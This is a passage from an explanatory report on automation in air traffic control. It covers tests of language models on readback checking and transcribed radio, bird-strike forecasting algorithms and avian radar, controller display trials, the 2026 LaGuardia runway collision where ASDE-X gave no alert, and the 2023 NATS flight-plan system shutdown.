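There is less direct evidence on vision-language models. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study of six such models at airports without control towers. The models received transcribed radio calls, weather reports, aircraft tracks and aeronautical charts, and had to distinguish normal situations from dangerous ones. They scored above 0.85 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives each category equal weight. This is encouraging because the task required combining several kinds of information. But a chart is a drawing of the airspace and does not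 show what is on the runway at that moment, so the result does not show whether a model would recognise gulls in a grainy image at dusk.

A more detailed test comes from readback monitoring. When a controller issues an instruction, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learned prototype that checks these readbacks and would alert the controller to errors. A small classifier trained on 2,456 exchanges passes its answer to a language model with 14 billion parameters. The language model also receives some worked examples, then makes the final choice to label the readback as correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard or unknown. The table gives the accuracy of several versions on 1,140 test exchanges.

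| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model alone, no examples | 47.98% |
| Language model with the most similar examples, four per label | 65.70% |
| SCOPE without the small classifier | 73.77% |
| Small classifier alone | 87.02% |
| Full SCOPE, four examples per label | 91.05% |

The first figure equals the share of correct readbacks in the test, 547 of 1,140. The F1 score for the same version, 31.12%, also matches what a program would get by labelling every readback "correct", if the labels are weighted by how often they occur, so the language model apparently did this. Its training text very likely included plenty about aviation, but without examples from this task it seems to have treated every exchange as routine.

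The full system's results support the case for broad knowledge. The small classifier alone correctly labelled 72.39% of the incorrect readbacks, and adding the language model raised this to 91.05%. Incorrect readbacks are the most dangerous cases, such as a wrong altitude or heading in a sentence that otherwise sounds right. The language model can compare the details, while the small classifier tends to treat two similar sentences as equivalent.

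Two features of the test limit how far this result applies. Genuine readback errors are hard to collect, so Deng and colleagues made most of the faulty examples by altering real, correct readbacks. These errors are therefore kinds the researchers had already thought of. The "unknown" label is also a weak test of new situations, because it covers ordinary exchanges that aren't readbacks, such as requests for clarification, and the team used 204 of these to set the boundary between known and unknown. The language model added little to the small classifier's performance on this label.

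### Where the failures move

Critics of the broad-knowledge argument can accept that language models recognise more hazards, but they object that the system now depends on accurate transcription, a suitable prompt and a reliable record of the conversation, any of which can fail. Several of the 2026 tests found such failures even in routine traffic.

Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, tested eleven models on about 1,000 transcribed messages from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. The models had to identify the type of action in each message and details such as the call sign, taxiway and runway. One measure gave partial credit and weighted the details by how dangerous five licensed controllers judged an error to be. The best model scored 0.69 out of 1. A stricter measure gave no credit if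 the action or any critical detail was wrong, and the best score was 0.42.

The errors were concentrated in details where mistakes are dangerous. The leading models often identified call signs and radio frequencies with more than 94% accuracy, but several weaker models fell below 20% on runway identifiers. The messages contained only 68 runway mentions, so the exact runway percentages are uncertain. The models had not been trained for the task, so some of the gap might be easy to close. Still, a system that recognises "birds on the runway" but attaches the warning to the wrong runway could increase the danger.

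Controllers and pilots speak over the radio, so Chang and colleagues also tested speech recognition. They transcribed recordings with Whisper and gave the text to GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker models in the comparison. With the large version of Whisper, the strict score fell from 0.16 on clean transcripts to 0.00, and the partial-credit score fell from 0.45 to 0.07. A stronger language model could probably use context to correct some of the errors, but it could not reliably restore a runway number missing from the transcript. This is another case of the missing-variable problem, caused here by the speech recognition software.

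A conversation adds another source of error, because each reply becomes part of the next input. Ghazanfari and colleagues had nine language models play the controller for a light aircraft touring the San Francisco Bay area. The pilot's lines came from a real flight, and the researchers compared the models' replies with what the real controllers had said. They ran 540 conversations of 36 turns each, using different prompts and settings. The models reproduced the form of controller speech well but often got the operational content wrong.

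At one point, the controller should have ended radar service and passed the aircraft to Hayward tower on a new frequency. One model had fallen into a pattern of simple acknowledgements and replied only "Roger". When its earlier replies were replaced with those of the real controllers, it gave the right facility and frequency. The model could therefore produce the correct reply, but its own earlier mistakes had led it to the wrong one. This matters for rare events because they tend to make conversations longer and less standard. A controller dealing with gulls may cancel a clearance, order a go-around and answer questions from both crews within a minute.

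Adding more instructions did not solve the problem. A pilot reviewed the models' early mistakes, and the researchers turned them into rules and counterexamples. The least scripted prompts still performed best, and performance with the most heavily scripted one collapsed as errors accumulated. Deng and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to the wording of the input. A version of their language model that was not trained to follow instructions scored about 76% with no examples, but only 43–46% when they added examples meant to help. An airport that added a special rule about birds to a prompt would therefore have to retest ordinary traffic as well.

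Using a second language model to check the first may catch inconsistent mistakes, such as the skipped steps in the cockpit tests. It will be less useful for mistakes that the models share, because the second model may agree with the first one's error. Yuan and colleagues found that different models went against the aircraft's handbook for some of the same reasons.

On this evidence, language models are most useful when another component or a person has already described the hazard accurately and somebody has time to check the answer. They therefore cannot replace a bird sensor, and it is hard to find time to check their answers when a jet is on final approach. In the tests at Changi, the models took between 3.4 and 20.2 seconds on average to process a message. At 140 knots, the second jet covers about 0.8 nautical miles in 20 seconds, more than a quarter of its remaining distance.

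Replacing SCOPE's language model with a smaller one of 4 billion parameters cut the average time to 3.17 seconds but lowered accuracy to 88.07%. Deng and colleagues argue that this could still be fast enough, because a pilot takes one to three seconds to read back an instruction and the aircraft takes several more to respond. But they tested the system on text that trained controllers had transcribed from the recordings. In a working tower, speech recognition would have to produce that text first, which would add delay and mistakes.

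## Predicting flocks for the control tower

Software in the tower can't react to the gulls until something detects them. Airports can use cameras, weather radar or radar built to track birds. Both kinds of radar work best on birds in flight, so a flock sitting on the runway is harder to detect.

### What each sensor misses

An avian radar sends out pulses of radio waves and records the echoes from birds' bodies. As its antenna turns, software joins the echoes from successive turns into a track. According to slides from Ohio University (2016), the FAA asks that, in moderate clutter (unwanted echoes from the ground and buildings), the radar detect one standard bird, about the size of a crow, with 90% confidence at one nautical mile and 75% at three. It should also update positions at least every five seconds. A gull flying at 12 metres per second covers 60 metres in that time, the full width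 of a large runway.

A track from such a radar can lack details that a forecast needs. The avian radar at Eindhoven in the Netherlands, which supplied much of the data for the simulations described here, gave birds' positions but not their heights, although newer models do measure height. Radar is also poor at telling species apart. FAA researchers who worked with two avian radars found them robust and reliable, but the pair did not cover the whole airport, and nobody had set them up to alert controllers. Birds on the ground are even harder to detect, because their echoes mix with those from the surrounding grass and pavement.

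Weather radar reaches farther and higher, but it measures how many birds are in a volume of air and does not follow individuals. The Dutch weather radar at De Bilt gives the birds' average speed and direction about every five minutes, which is enough to detect a night of heavy migration but far too coarse to predict when a particular flock will arrive. It also misses the low air where most strikes happen. In one set of simulations based on Dutch data, 93% of the birds flew between 200 and 1,000 metres, where the weather radar supplied the data, but 79% of the strikes happened below 200 metres.

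Cameras can show birds standing on the runway and may help identify the species. Ordinary cameras need light, while infrared cameras detect body heat in the dark, but fog and distance degrade the images from both. A single camera also shows which direction a flock is in but not reliably how far away it is, so the flock is hard for software to locate, as it is for a controller with binoculars.

A few airports have equipment that monitors the runway surface. Seattle-Tacoma installed a radar system made for finding debris on its centre runway in late 2015 to detect and deter birds and other wildlife, according to the thesis *Bird & Wildlife Patterns at SEATAC Airport*. This kind of sensor is better suited to detecting gulls that have already landed than a radar scanning the sky, but it protects only the runway where it is installed.

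### From a track to a delayed take-off

To forecast a collision, software projects the paths of the bird and the aircraft and checks how close they will come. Isabel Metz of the German Aerospace Center and her colleagues built a bird strike advisory system that does this with hand-written rules and no machine learning. In a real tower, the system would advise the controller to delay a departure and the controller would decide, but in the simulations every delay took effect automatically.

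Thousands of birds may be in the air around an airport, and comparing each of them with the jet at every moment would take too long. The algorithm described in *The Efficacy of Operational Bird Strike Prevention* (Metz, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides time into slices and the airspace into blocks 1,000 metres long, 1,000 metres wide and 100 metres high. It works out which blocks the jet will cross and when, then keeps only the birds in those blocks and the neighbouring ones. It includes the neighbouring blocks because a bird just across a boundary could still be in the way.

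For the remaining birds, the algorithm precisely compares their paths with the jet's, checking positions 20 times for each second of flight. It treats the jet, an Airbus A320, as a flat disc with a radius of about 20 metres and a height of about one metre, minus a section at the rear that birds rarely hit. Each bird has a smaller disc whose size depends on its weight, and a flock has one circle enclosing all its members. If the shapes overlap, the algorithm predicts a strike. It can miss an overlap that lasts less than a twentieth of a second, because the overlap may fall between two checks.

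A predicted strike postpones the take-off by at least five seconds, and at most until the bird has left the critical area. Arrivals have priority, to avoid go-arounds. If the new departure time is too close to a landing, the departing jet has to wait until the arriving aircraft has landed. The departures behind it may then have to wait too, so one bird can delay several flights on a busy runway.

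### Results with perfect foresight

Metz's team created 8,000 daily flight plans for an airport with a single runway. Half had 500 flights and half had 900, the same traffic as the example runway. Combining each plan with low, medium and high levels of bird movement produced 24,000 scenarios. The researchers gave the algorithm every bird's actual future path instead of a forecast, to check that the code worked and to find out how much the idea could achieve at best.

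The algorithm prevented 99.33% of strikes among departures that had not inherited a delay from an earlier aircraft. These departures, 92% of the total, give the fairest comparison because they met the same birds in the original and revised schedules. Across all departures, the strike rate fell by 97%, from 63.26 to 1.76 per 10,000. The false-alert rate was 0.04%, but the algorithm had perfect knowledge of the future, so we can infer little from that rate about a working system.

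Even with perfect foresight, the algorithm sometimes delayed flights too long. Metz and colleagues set the limit at ten minutes, because a European flight with an assigned departure slot may leave up to ten minutes late. In the scenarios with 900 flights and many birds, the algorithm delayed 15% of flights by an average of 192 seconds, and the longest delay was 2,135 seconds (nearly 36 minutes). In dense traffic, most delays resulted from delays to earlier departures, because flights were scheduled close together. With 500 flights a day, no delay exceeded 486 seconds (about 8 minutes).

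In the busiest scenarios, it took 14 delays to prevent one strike. If only 4% of strikes cause damage, as in the US reports for 2024, preventing one damaging strike takes about 350 delays. This strongly supports delaying flights only for birds that could do real damage, as Metz's team also concluded.

The simulated strike rates were about three times too high, as the researchers had found in earlier work. Real birds often dodge aircraft, but the simulated birds didn't react to them. Eindhoven also had only 80 to 120 movements a day when the radar recorded its birds, and quiet runways attract more birds. The excess strikes inflate both the algorithm's apparent benefit and its delays, so a real airport would probably see less of both. Even a third of the simulated rate, about 21 per 10,000 departures, is roughly five times the 4.1 strikes per 10,000 movements reported at larger US airports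 in 2024. Unreported strikes may account for part of that gap.

The algorithm also does nothing for arrivals, so it would not help the second jet in the example. A go-around through a flock can be more dangerous than landing, because the engines are at high power when they take in birds. EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, advises crews to continue the approach unless they are reasonably confident that a go-around will avoid the birds.

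### A flock that has already landed

The algorithm would do little to help the first jet either, because it accounts only for birds that are in the air at the planned take-off time. It misses birds that take off once the aircraft has started to roll, and Metz attributes the strikes that remained under perfect foresight to those birds.

Gulls sitting on the runway are this kind of bird. In the follow-up study, the software treated a bird as landed if the avian radar had not recorded it for five seconds, and the researchers added another five seconds as a safety margin. So about ten seconds after the last gull settled, the software would stop counting the flock. The algorithm would find no airborne birds in the jet's path and recommend no delay. The jet would begin its takeoff roll, and its noise would send the gulls up too late for the system to intervene.

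The software needs a sensor that covers the runway surface and a rule for what to do when birds are standing there. A better flight-path forecast wouldn't solve this problem, because standing birds have no flight path to extend when the software must decide. The simplest rule is to hold every departure until someone has cleared the birds. That is safe, but it can delay many flights on a runway where birds are common, as two of Metz's variants showed.

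### When the software has to forecast

*Analysis of Risk-Based Operational Bird Strike Prevention* (Metz, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the algorithm without perfect foresight. It received only the positions recorded up to the planned take-off time. It used linear regression to find the straight line that best fitted those positions, and assumed that the bird would continue along it. This too is a fixed calculation on one bird's track, with no training on the behaviour of earlier birds.

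The algorithm then scored how likely a collision was:

*P* = (*R* / *U*₁) × (*R* / *U*₂)

*R* is the combined radius of the aircraft and the bird, at least 25 metres in this version. *U*₁ is the uncertainty in the bird's path, measured by how far the bird has strayed from the line, up to 20 metres. *U*₂ is the uncertainty in its timing. To find it, the algorithm calculates when the bird would reach the runway at its slowest and fastest recorded speeds, then multiplies the difference between the two times by the bird's current speed.

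Suppose a gull is 600 metres from the runway centreline and flying towards it at 12 metres per second, but its recorded speed has varied between 10 and 15. It could arrive in 40 to 60 seconds, so *U*₂ is 12 × 20, or 240 metres. If it has strayed 20 metres from its line and *R* is 25 metres, *P* is 1.25 × 0.104, or about 0.13. The algorithm required at least 0.3 for a delay, so it would not hold the jet. For the same gull at 150 metres, the arrival window shrinks to five seconds and *P* rises to 0.52, enough for a delay. But a take-off roll lasts about half a minute, and the forecast has to cover birds that will arrive near the end of the roll or later.

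As written, the formula gives a score and not a true probability, because *R* is always larger than *U*₁, which makes the first factor greater than 1. A straight track can therefore make up for an uncertain arrival time, which may have contributed to the false alerts. If the distant gull had stayed within five metres of its line, for example, its score would also be 0.52, although its arrival time would be just as uncertain.

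The algorithm also delayed a flight only if a strike could cause damage. The threshold, taken from European engine certification rules, was about 4,300 joules, or 30% of the impact energy of a 2.7 kg bird at 200 knots. A single rook-sized bird of 0.62 kg, hit at 80 metres per second, would deliver about 2,000 joules and so cause no delay. Finally, the algorithm acted only on birds expected to cross the line of the runway. It ignored birds lingering nearby, partly because airport wildlife staff deal with them and partly because the data from quiet Eindhoven contained too many.

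Metz's doctoral thesis, *Air Traffic Control Advisory System for the Prevention of Bird Strikes* (2021), also reports two earlier variants that did count lingering birds. The table compares the three versions in the main set of simulations.

| Version | Birds that could delay a take-off | Average delays per day | Strikes per 10,000 flights, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only | Lingering and crossing | 211 | 58 → 25 |
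| Probability and damage | Lingering and crossing, if damage was likely | 104 | 58 → 52 |
| Final version | Crossing only, if damage was likely | 7 | 57.80 → 58.02 |

The first variant, which held aircraft whenever birds were lingering on the runway, was the only one to reduce strikes substantially. It more than halved the strike rate but delayed 49% of departures, and at the busier airport it pushed 10% of departures past closing time. The second variant delayed 23% of departures and reduced strikes much less. The 49% and 23% figures overstate the delays for a busy airport because the simulated runway had too many birds.

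The final version kept traffic moving, with only 0.8% of its delays exceeding ten minutes and the longest lasting 21 minutes. The delays occurred mainly on days with dense traffic and high strike risk, when it delayed 6.64% of departures. But the overall strike rate did not change enough to matter. It rose by 0.4% in the first set of simulations (the paper gives 0.8%, which does not match its own rates) and fell by 0.2% in a second set, which used bird records from other days in the same weeks.

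The algorithm prevented 139 collisions in the main set and 9 in the second, counting only aircraft with no inherited delay. The paper does not report these as a share of all strikes or give a total for false alerts, so the overall rates are the best measure of what the system achieved. The threshold of 0.3 was supposed to catch about a quarter of strikes with crossing birds. Most of the strikes it missed had enough energy to count as damaging, but the algorithm had scored their probability at barely above zero.

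Metz's team attributes the unchanged strike rate to delays passed on from earlier flights, which can cause a jet that would have departed safely to hit a bird. But the same delays may also save a jet that would have hit one. Random rescheduling should therefore leave the average roughly unchanged. Any improvement has to come from the flights that the algorithm delays to avoid birds, and there were too few of those to noticeably change the total.

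The forecasts went wrong mostly on timing. Birds that caused false alerts were at most 15 metres from their predicted line when the aircraft passed, which is close enough to be useful. But their predicted arrival times were off by up to almost 60 seconds, and even for correct alerts the error reached 20 seconds. A jet travelling at 80 metres per second covers 1.6 kilometres in 20 seconds, so knowing where a bird will cross the runway is of limited use with a timing error that large.

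### What controllers made of bird displays

A forecast also has to reach a person who is already busy with aircraft. In March 2015, the FAA invited tower controllers to a laboratory simulation of Philadelphia's airport to try different ways of showing them birds. Hale and Koros (2016) describe the trial in *Wildlife Surveillance Concept Human-in-the-Loop Laboratory Demonstration*. Its six participants came from Denver, Memphis, Orlando and Salt Lake City, and the researchers recruited them from airports with the worst bird problems. (Slides by the FAA (2024) give the number as five.)

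Each controller worked under four conditions. In the baseline, only pilots reported birds. The "target" condition added a symbol and a label for each bird threat to the main radar display. The "text" condition put a short message in the corner of that display and sounded a tone when the message changed. In the "supervisor" condition, a researcher handed the controller the same message, as a supervisor might.

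All six controllers wanted more accurate and current information about birds. Most preferred the symbols, which gave exact positions to pass on to pilots, while one preferred the text because it was easier to interpret. They liked the supervisor arrangement least, since it would give supervisors more work and make it less clear who was responsible for the warning. Compared with having no bird system, workload was not significantly higher with the symbols, and it was lower with the text or the supervisor's message. The controllers suggested showing text by default and letting each person switch on the symbols when traffic was light.

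These results are encouraging, but a trial with six people is too small to detect a modest increase in workload. Volunteers from airports with severe bird problems are also more likely than most to welcome a bird display. The researchers scripted the bird activity, so the trial could not show how controllers would treat a display fed by an imperfect radar. The Metz forecasts, with timing errors of up to a minute, would test controllers' patience much more.

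Extra information may also compete with other new duties for controllers' attention. Metz and Schier-Morgenthal (2024), in *Extending air traffic control tasks to control air taxis*, put ten controllers through live simulations that combined wildlife warnings with small passenger aircraft flying at low altitude. Each new thing to monitor could distract controllers from the rest of the traffic, so testing a bird display on its own probably overstates its benefits.

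### Bird radar at airports, and what learning could add

Airports have mostly bought avian radar for their wildlife staff, who use it to find where birds gather. In 2021, Metz and colleagues wrote that controllers usually had no link to its output, but named King Shaka International Airport in Durban, South Africa, as a promising exception. Millions of wintering swallows cross the line of the runway there twice a day, and a radar-based system can lead controllers to delay departures when they do. Timing is the hardest part of the Metz forecasts, but the swallows keep such a regular schedule that it is largely known in advance. Durban's experience does not transfer to the much harder case of gulls that drop onto a runway without warning.

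South Korea's transport ministry announced in early 2025, after the Muan crash, that it would install bird-detection radar at the country's airports. The radar should give wildlife patrols earlier warning. It can also help controllers, but only if the data reaches the tower in a form they can use.

Recent proposals for using such data in the tower remain close to the 2021 concept. Metz and de Cuba (2025) contrast today's broad notices, such as a warning of increased risk from dawn to dusk, with a specific recommendation to delay a take-off by one minute because a flock of pelicans is crossing. In August 2026, Nohara and Dolbeer (2026) told a US conference on aviation wildlife that managing aircraft instead of birds would be a "paradigm shift". They described strikes during climb and approach as "presently non-mitigated" and asked whether 2026 technology could address them. They called avian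 radar very helpful but not essential for managing birds on the airport itself. Their slides come from Accipiter Radar, which sells avian radar and would gain from the change, but they are still good evidence that holding aircraft for birds had not become routine.

Machine learning might improve the forecasts. Metz and colleagues recommended using deep learning to train large neural networks on several years of bird movements at each airport. Data are less scarce for bird movements than for strikes, because an avian radar records ordinary flights all day. A model could learn when gulls at a particular airport leave their roost, or how their speed changes in a headwind, which a straight line fitted to a few radar positions cannot capture.

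Bird behaviour also varies widely from day to day. The two sets of simulations in the follow-up study used birds from the same calendar weeks, yet one had a strike rate 34% higher than the other before the algorithm did anything. The researchers suspect that wind, temperature and other weather conditions caused the difference, so a learned model would probably need those as inputs. To help with the gulls in the example, it would also need many recordings of flocks on the ground as a jet starts to roll, showing whether the birds stayed put or flew up. Avian radar is poorly suited to collecting these recordings because it tends to lose birds when they land.

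## Two failures of air traffic automation: LaGuardia in 2026 and the UK in 2023

The bird-strike algorithms have failed only in simulations, but two systems in daily use have failed with real traffic, one at New York's LaGuardia Airport in March 2026 and one at NATS, the British air navigation provider, in August 2023. There is no evidence that either used a machine-learned model. Both ran rules that programmers had written, so their failures show how automation can behave in unexpected conditions, not how neural networks fail. The LaGuardia system gave no alert as a fire truck drove into the path of a landing jet. The British system shut itself down, which protected aircraft but disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people.

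### How ASDE-X produces an alert

*NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision* (Funk, 2026) reports that LaGuardia is one of 35 major US airports with ASDE-X, a system that tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground. It shows their positions on displays in the tower and should sound an alarm when two of them are about to conflict. The system only advises the controller, who decides what to do.

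The system combines several kinds of surveillance data. Surface radar picks up echoes from vehicles and aircraft but cannot identify them. Transponders transmit an identity, and some also transmit a position. Receivers around the airfield can also locate a transponder by comparing when its signal reaches each of them. Radio waves travel about 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond, so if a signal reaches one receiver a tenth of a microsecond before another, the transponder is about 30 metres closer to the first.

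As with avian radar, software then joins successive detections into tracks and checks whether any tracks are likely to meet. Building a track is easy when a vehicle has a transponder, because each of its signals carries the same identity. With radar alone, the software has to work out which echo belongs to which vehicle. If two trucks stop close together, their echoes can merge into one, and when the trucks separate, the software may be unable to tell which is which. Alerting on such doubtful tracks would probably cause many false alarms, but ignoring them means a real conflict can go unreported.

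### Twenty seconds from clearance to collision

Late on 22 March 2026, a United Airlines jet at LaGuardia reported an odour in the cabin after two rejected take-offs. Seven emergency vehicles set out to help, and their route crossed runway 4. Two controllers were in the tower. One was coordinating the emergency, so the runway controller was also talking to traffic on the taxiways. Funk reports that delays had pushed the number of flights after 10 p.m. to more than double the number scheduled.

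According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the convoy first called the tower at 23:35:47, but another transmission blocked the call. An Air Canada Express regional jet was then 3.7 nautical miles from the crossing, and the convoy might have had time to cross safely. The controller asked which vehicle needed to cross almost a minute later, when the jet was 1.5 nautical miles away.

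| Time | Landing jet | Lead fire truck |
|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | Receives clearance to land | Still at the fire station |
| 23:36:51 | 1.2 nautical miles from the crossing | Waiting 460 feet from the runway; red warning lights come on |
| 23:37:04 | 4,400 feet from the crossing | Receives clearance to cross |
| 23:37:07 | 3,700 feet away | Confirms the clearance and starts moving |
| 23:37:17 | Touches down 1,450 feet away | Has passed the line where vehicles should hold, at 24 mph |
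| 23:37:20 | Starts braking | Just over 100 feet from the runway, at 29 mph |
| 23:37:21 | Still braking | Red lights go out |
| 23:37:24 | Hits the truck at about 90 knots | Has just entered the runway |

The controller first told the truck to stop about nine seconds before the collision, immediately after giving an instruction to another aircraft. The firefighter who operated the truck's water turret heard "stop, stop, stop" but did not know who it was for. He understood only when the controller repeated the order with the truck's call sign, and then noticed that the truck was already on the runway. The collision killed both pilots and injured 39 other people.

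### Why ASDE-X gave no alert

The FAA's technical centre found that ASDE-X could not form a high-confidence track because the emergency vehicles were so close together that their radar echoes kept merging and separating. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy quoted this finding two days after the crash, according to AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026). The display showed two targets for the seven vehicles, and a replay of the data showed neither target moving onto the runway. Without a reliable track for the truck, the software could not compare its path with the jet's.

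Terminal radar filters out the gulls, but the radar at LaGuardia did detect the convoy, at least intermittently. The software could not turn the echoes into separate vehicles. Investigators have not reported a broken part, and technicians had carried out the system's weekly maintenance the day before.

Convoys of emergency vehicles form when something else has already gone wrong. The odour on the United jet brought seven vehicles close together, which made them hard to track, and it also occupied one of the two controllers. Safety calculations can greatly underestimate risk if they treat controller errors and missed alarms as independent. Suppose a controller wrongly clears 1 in 100,000 runway crossings and the alarm misses 1 in 100 of the resulting conflicts. Multiplying the two gives one undetected conflict in 10 million crossings. Now suppose that 1 crossing in 1,000 takes place during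 an emergency, when the controller's error rate rises to 1 in 1,000 and the alarm misses half of all conflicts. Emergencies alone would then add one undetected conflict per 2 million crossings, five times the risk from all ordinary crossings. These rates are invented, but they show how a rare situation can account for most of the risk when it weakens two protections at once.

### The transponders, the clearance and the lights

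None of the seven vehicles had a transponder. The NTSB says that without them ASDE-X could not identify each vehicle or reliably determine its position. AviationPros' *Port Authority Fire Truck in Fatal LaGuardia Airport Crash* cites a source at the Port Authority, which runs LaGuardia, who said that in May 2025 the FAA encouraged airports to fit transponders but did not require them. After the preliminary report, the Port Authority decided to install them at its three main airports, according to CBS News' *Deadly LaGuardia Airport crash investigation prompts Port Authority to install transponders*. Rick Castaldo, a retired FAA engineer who helped install earlier versions of ASDE-X, blamed cost for the delay in fitting vehicles. He supported the decision to install transponders but said it was hard to tell whether one would have prevented the crash.

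The timing supports his caution. The truck waited in the correct place until 23:37:07, and by about 23:37:15 the controller was telling its crew to stop. If ASDE-X needed to detect movement before it could predict a conflict, a perfect alert would have given the controller at most eight more seconds. That could well have been enough, because the truck was still more than 400 feet from the runway four seconds after it set off. But the crew would have had to understand the order, and they did not understand the first one they received.

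A separate problem is that the controller let the truck cross less than two minutes after he cleared the jet to land. AviationPros reports that radio recordings indicate the controllers knew where the truck was. A better display would therefore have told him little new about its position, but an alarm might still have reminded him of the jet. Homendy cautioned against blaming distraction. The NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause, which she expected to take 12 to 24 months.

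In August 2026 the FAA determined that two controllers had left work an hour early that night, according to ABC7's *2 air traffic controllers left early on night of deadly LaGuardia plane* (2026). The NTSB's preliminary report had described having two people in the tower as consistent with the normal night schedule. The early departures make staffing a more serious question, but they do not show that extra controllers would have stopped the clearance.

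The red runway entrance lights did work. ASDE-X switches them on when an aircraft is approaching, to warn traffic on the taxiways not to enter the runway. They need a good track of the aircraft but not of the vehicle, so the confusion over the convoy did not affect them. They came on 13 seconds before the controller cleared the truck, and the truck then drove towards them for about 14 seconds while they were red. The preliminary report does not explain why the truck's crew continued. The tower's clearance contradicted the lights, and the crew were on their way to an emergency.

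The lights went out about three seconds before the collision, when the truck was almost at the runway's edge. The system is also designed to turn off the lights at each crossing two or three seconds before the aircraft arrives, presumably so that waiting traffic can move promptly once it has passed. This is safe if everyone has stopped at the red lights, but a vehicle that has not stopped loses its warning. The truck's moving map could warn its crew that they were nearing a runway but could not predict a collision.

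### Would a camera have seen the truck?

The crash strengthened calls for AI that monitors runways with cameras. *LaGuardia Crash Bolsters Case for Using AI in Air Control Towers* (Whitley, Lee and Philip, 2026) describes a system at Hong Kong International Airport that combines camera images with radar, satellite data and flight plans. Unlike the predictive safety tools in US towers, it uses machine learning, including a neural network. It warns controllers, who make the decisions. Searidge, which built Aimee, supplies the system.

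Michael McCormick, a former FAA official now at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told Whitley and colleagues that such a system could have helped at LaGuardia because it could track vehicles with or without transponders. His argument is reasonable because a camera may still distinguish trucks whose radar echoes merge, and a second sensor with different weaknesses is less likely to fail at the same time as the first.

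A camera would have had difficulties too. The night was dark, with light rain in the area, and seven vehicles in a line can hide one another from a low angle, causing much the same confusion as merged radar echoes. Several cameras in different places would reduce this problem. A truck waiting at a runway is normal, so the system would also have had little time to react once the truck moved. Software that also monitored the radio could in principle have flagged the conflict as soon as the controller gave the clearance, three seconds before the truck moved, but only if it transcribed and interpreted the call almost instantly.

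The published evidence from Hong Kong consists mainly of demonstrations. In a simulator, reporters watched the system label a vehicle on the runway and warn the controller before a landing jet reached it. Staff also showed them an extreme scene in smoke and fog, with one aircraft burning on the runway, another about to land, and two more on fire near the terminal. Whitley and colleagues give no detection rate or number of false alarms for these scenes or for real traffic. Wesley Yung, Hong Kong's chief air traffic control officer, says the technology has greatly improved safety but gives no figures.

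Success in a simulator is weak evidence that a system will handle rare scenes at a real airport, because computer-generated pictures may lack glare, rain on the lens or an unusual group of vehicles. The demonstrations also involved aircraft and vehicles, so they provide no evidence about a flock of gulls. Replaying real recordings of night-time convoys would be a much better test. Some video of the LaGuardia collision already exists, since the NTSB used airport surveillance footage to check the lights. Until someone publishes such results, McCormick's "could have helped" is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

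### One flight plan with two places called DVL

The British failure began with a valid flight plan. Airlines file these plans before departure, listing the waypoints (named positions) an aircraft will pass. EUROCONTROL adds more waypoints and sends the plan to each country on the route. In the UK, a program called FPRSA-R extracts the British part of the route and passes it to the system that supplies controllers with flight data. It does this without a person's approval, although staff correct the few plans it rejects.

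On 28 August 2023, FPRSA-R received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the UK aviation regulator appointed, traces what happened:

1. The program found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, called APSOV.
2. It looked for the exit point and tried SITET, then ETRAT. It rejected both because EUROCONTROL had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan.
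3. It tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France, and found DVL in the original plan.
4. It accepted DVL as the exit. But the DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain.
5. The route now left UK airspace before entering it. The program treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, so that bad data could not reach controllers.

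A backup took over at once, received the same plan and followed the same steps to the same impossible route. It then disconnected too. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds.

The backup was in a separate room with its own power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. This arrangement protects well against a broken machine. If each machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day, and the breakdowns are independent, both will break down on the same day about once in a million days. But the arrangement offers no protection against an input that the software cannot handle. Two copies of a deterministic program respond to the same input identically, so the chance that both fail is the same as the chance that one does.

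A backup with separately written software might have kept working. NATS uses different software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the panel that developing, integrating and checking a second program is expensive. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, knew of any air traffic provider that used a second program for flight plans. Different programs can share a mistake, especially if both teams work from the same specification. A cheaper precaution would have been to keep the plan that had just stopped the main system from reaching the backup. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have included this.

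### How foreseeable was the failure?

NATS argues that the failure was extremely difficult to predict. It required six conditions at once, including a duplicated name on each side of UK airspace and an exit point missing from the original plan. Since 2018 the program had processed more than 15 million plans without such a failure, so iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage* described it as a "one in 15 million chance".

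That figure is a count of past plans, not a known probability of failure. By the rule of three, 15 million plans without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 5 million. FPRSA-R handled an average of roughly 8,300 plans a day, so that rate would mean a failure about every 20 months.

The record also included plans processed by an earlier version of the software, which were no evidence that the 2023 version could handle this one. Frequentis Comsoft substantially rewrote the program in 2021, and the new version lacked a check that the 2018 original had. In June 2024 NATS discovered that the original would have detected that the route made no sense, sent the plan to staff and continued processing the others.

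Duplicate names were a known hazard. According to the panel's review, more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a name with another. NATS had covered the problem in its design document, but Frequentis Comsoft left out the necessary logic when it wrote the code. NATS says, correctly, that nobody can test every combination of conditions, but the panel expected NATS and the manufacturer to test what the document specified. Testing the requirement for duplicate names would probably have exposed the omission, even if nobody had anticipated a flight over Devil's Lake.

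The panel and NATS also disagreed about the shutdown. NATS considered it the safest response because the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected, and because skipping a plan could corrupt later updates to it. The panel thought the system should have set the plan aside and continued. The discovery about the 2018 version supports the panel, since the older software could have done this with the plan that caused the failure. But the older version might not have handled every other kind of error, and the CAA has said it will work with NATS to make sure the repaired system can.

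### A long repair and a small manual reserve

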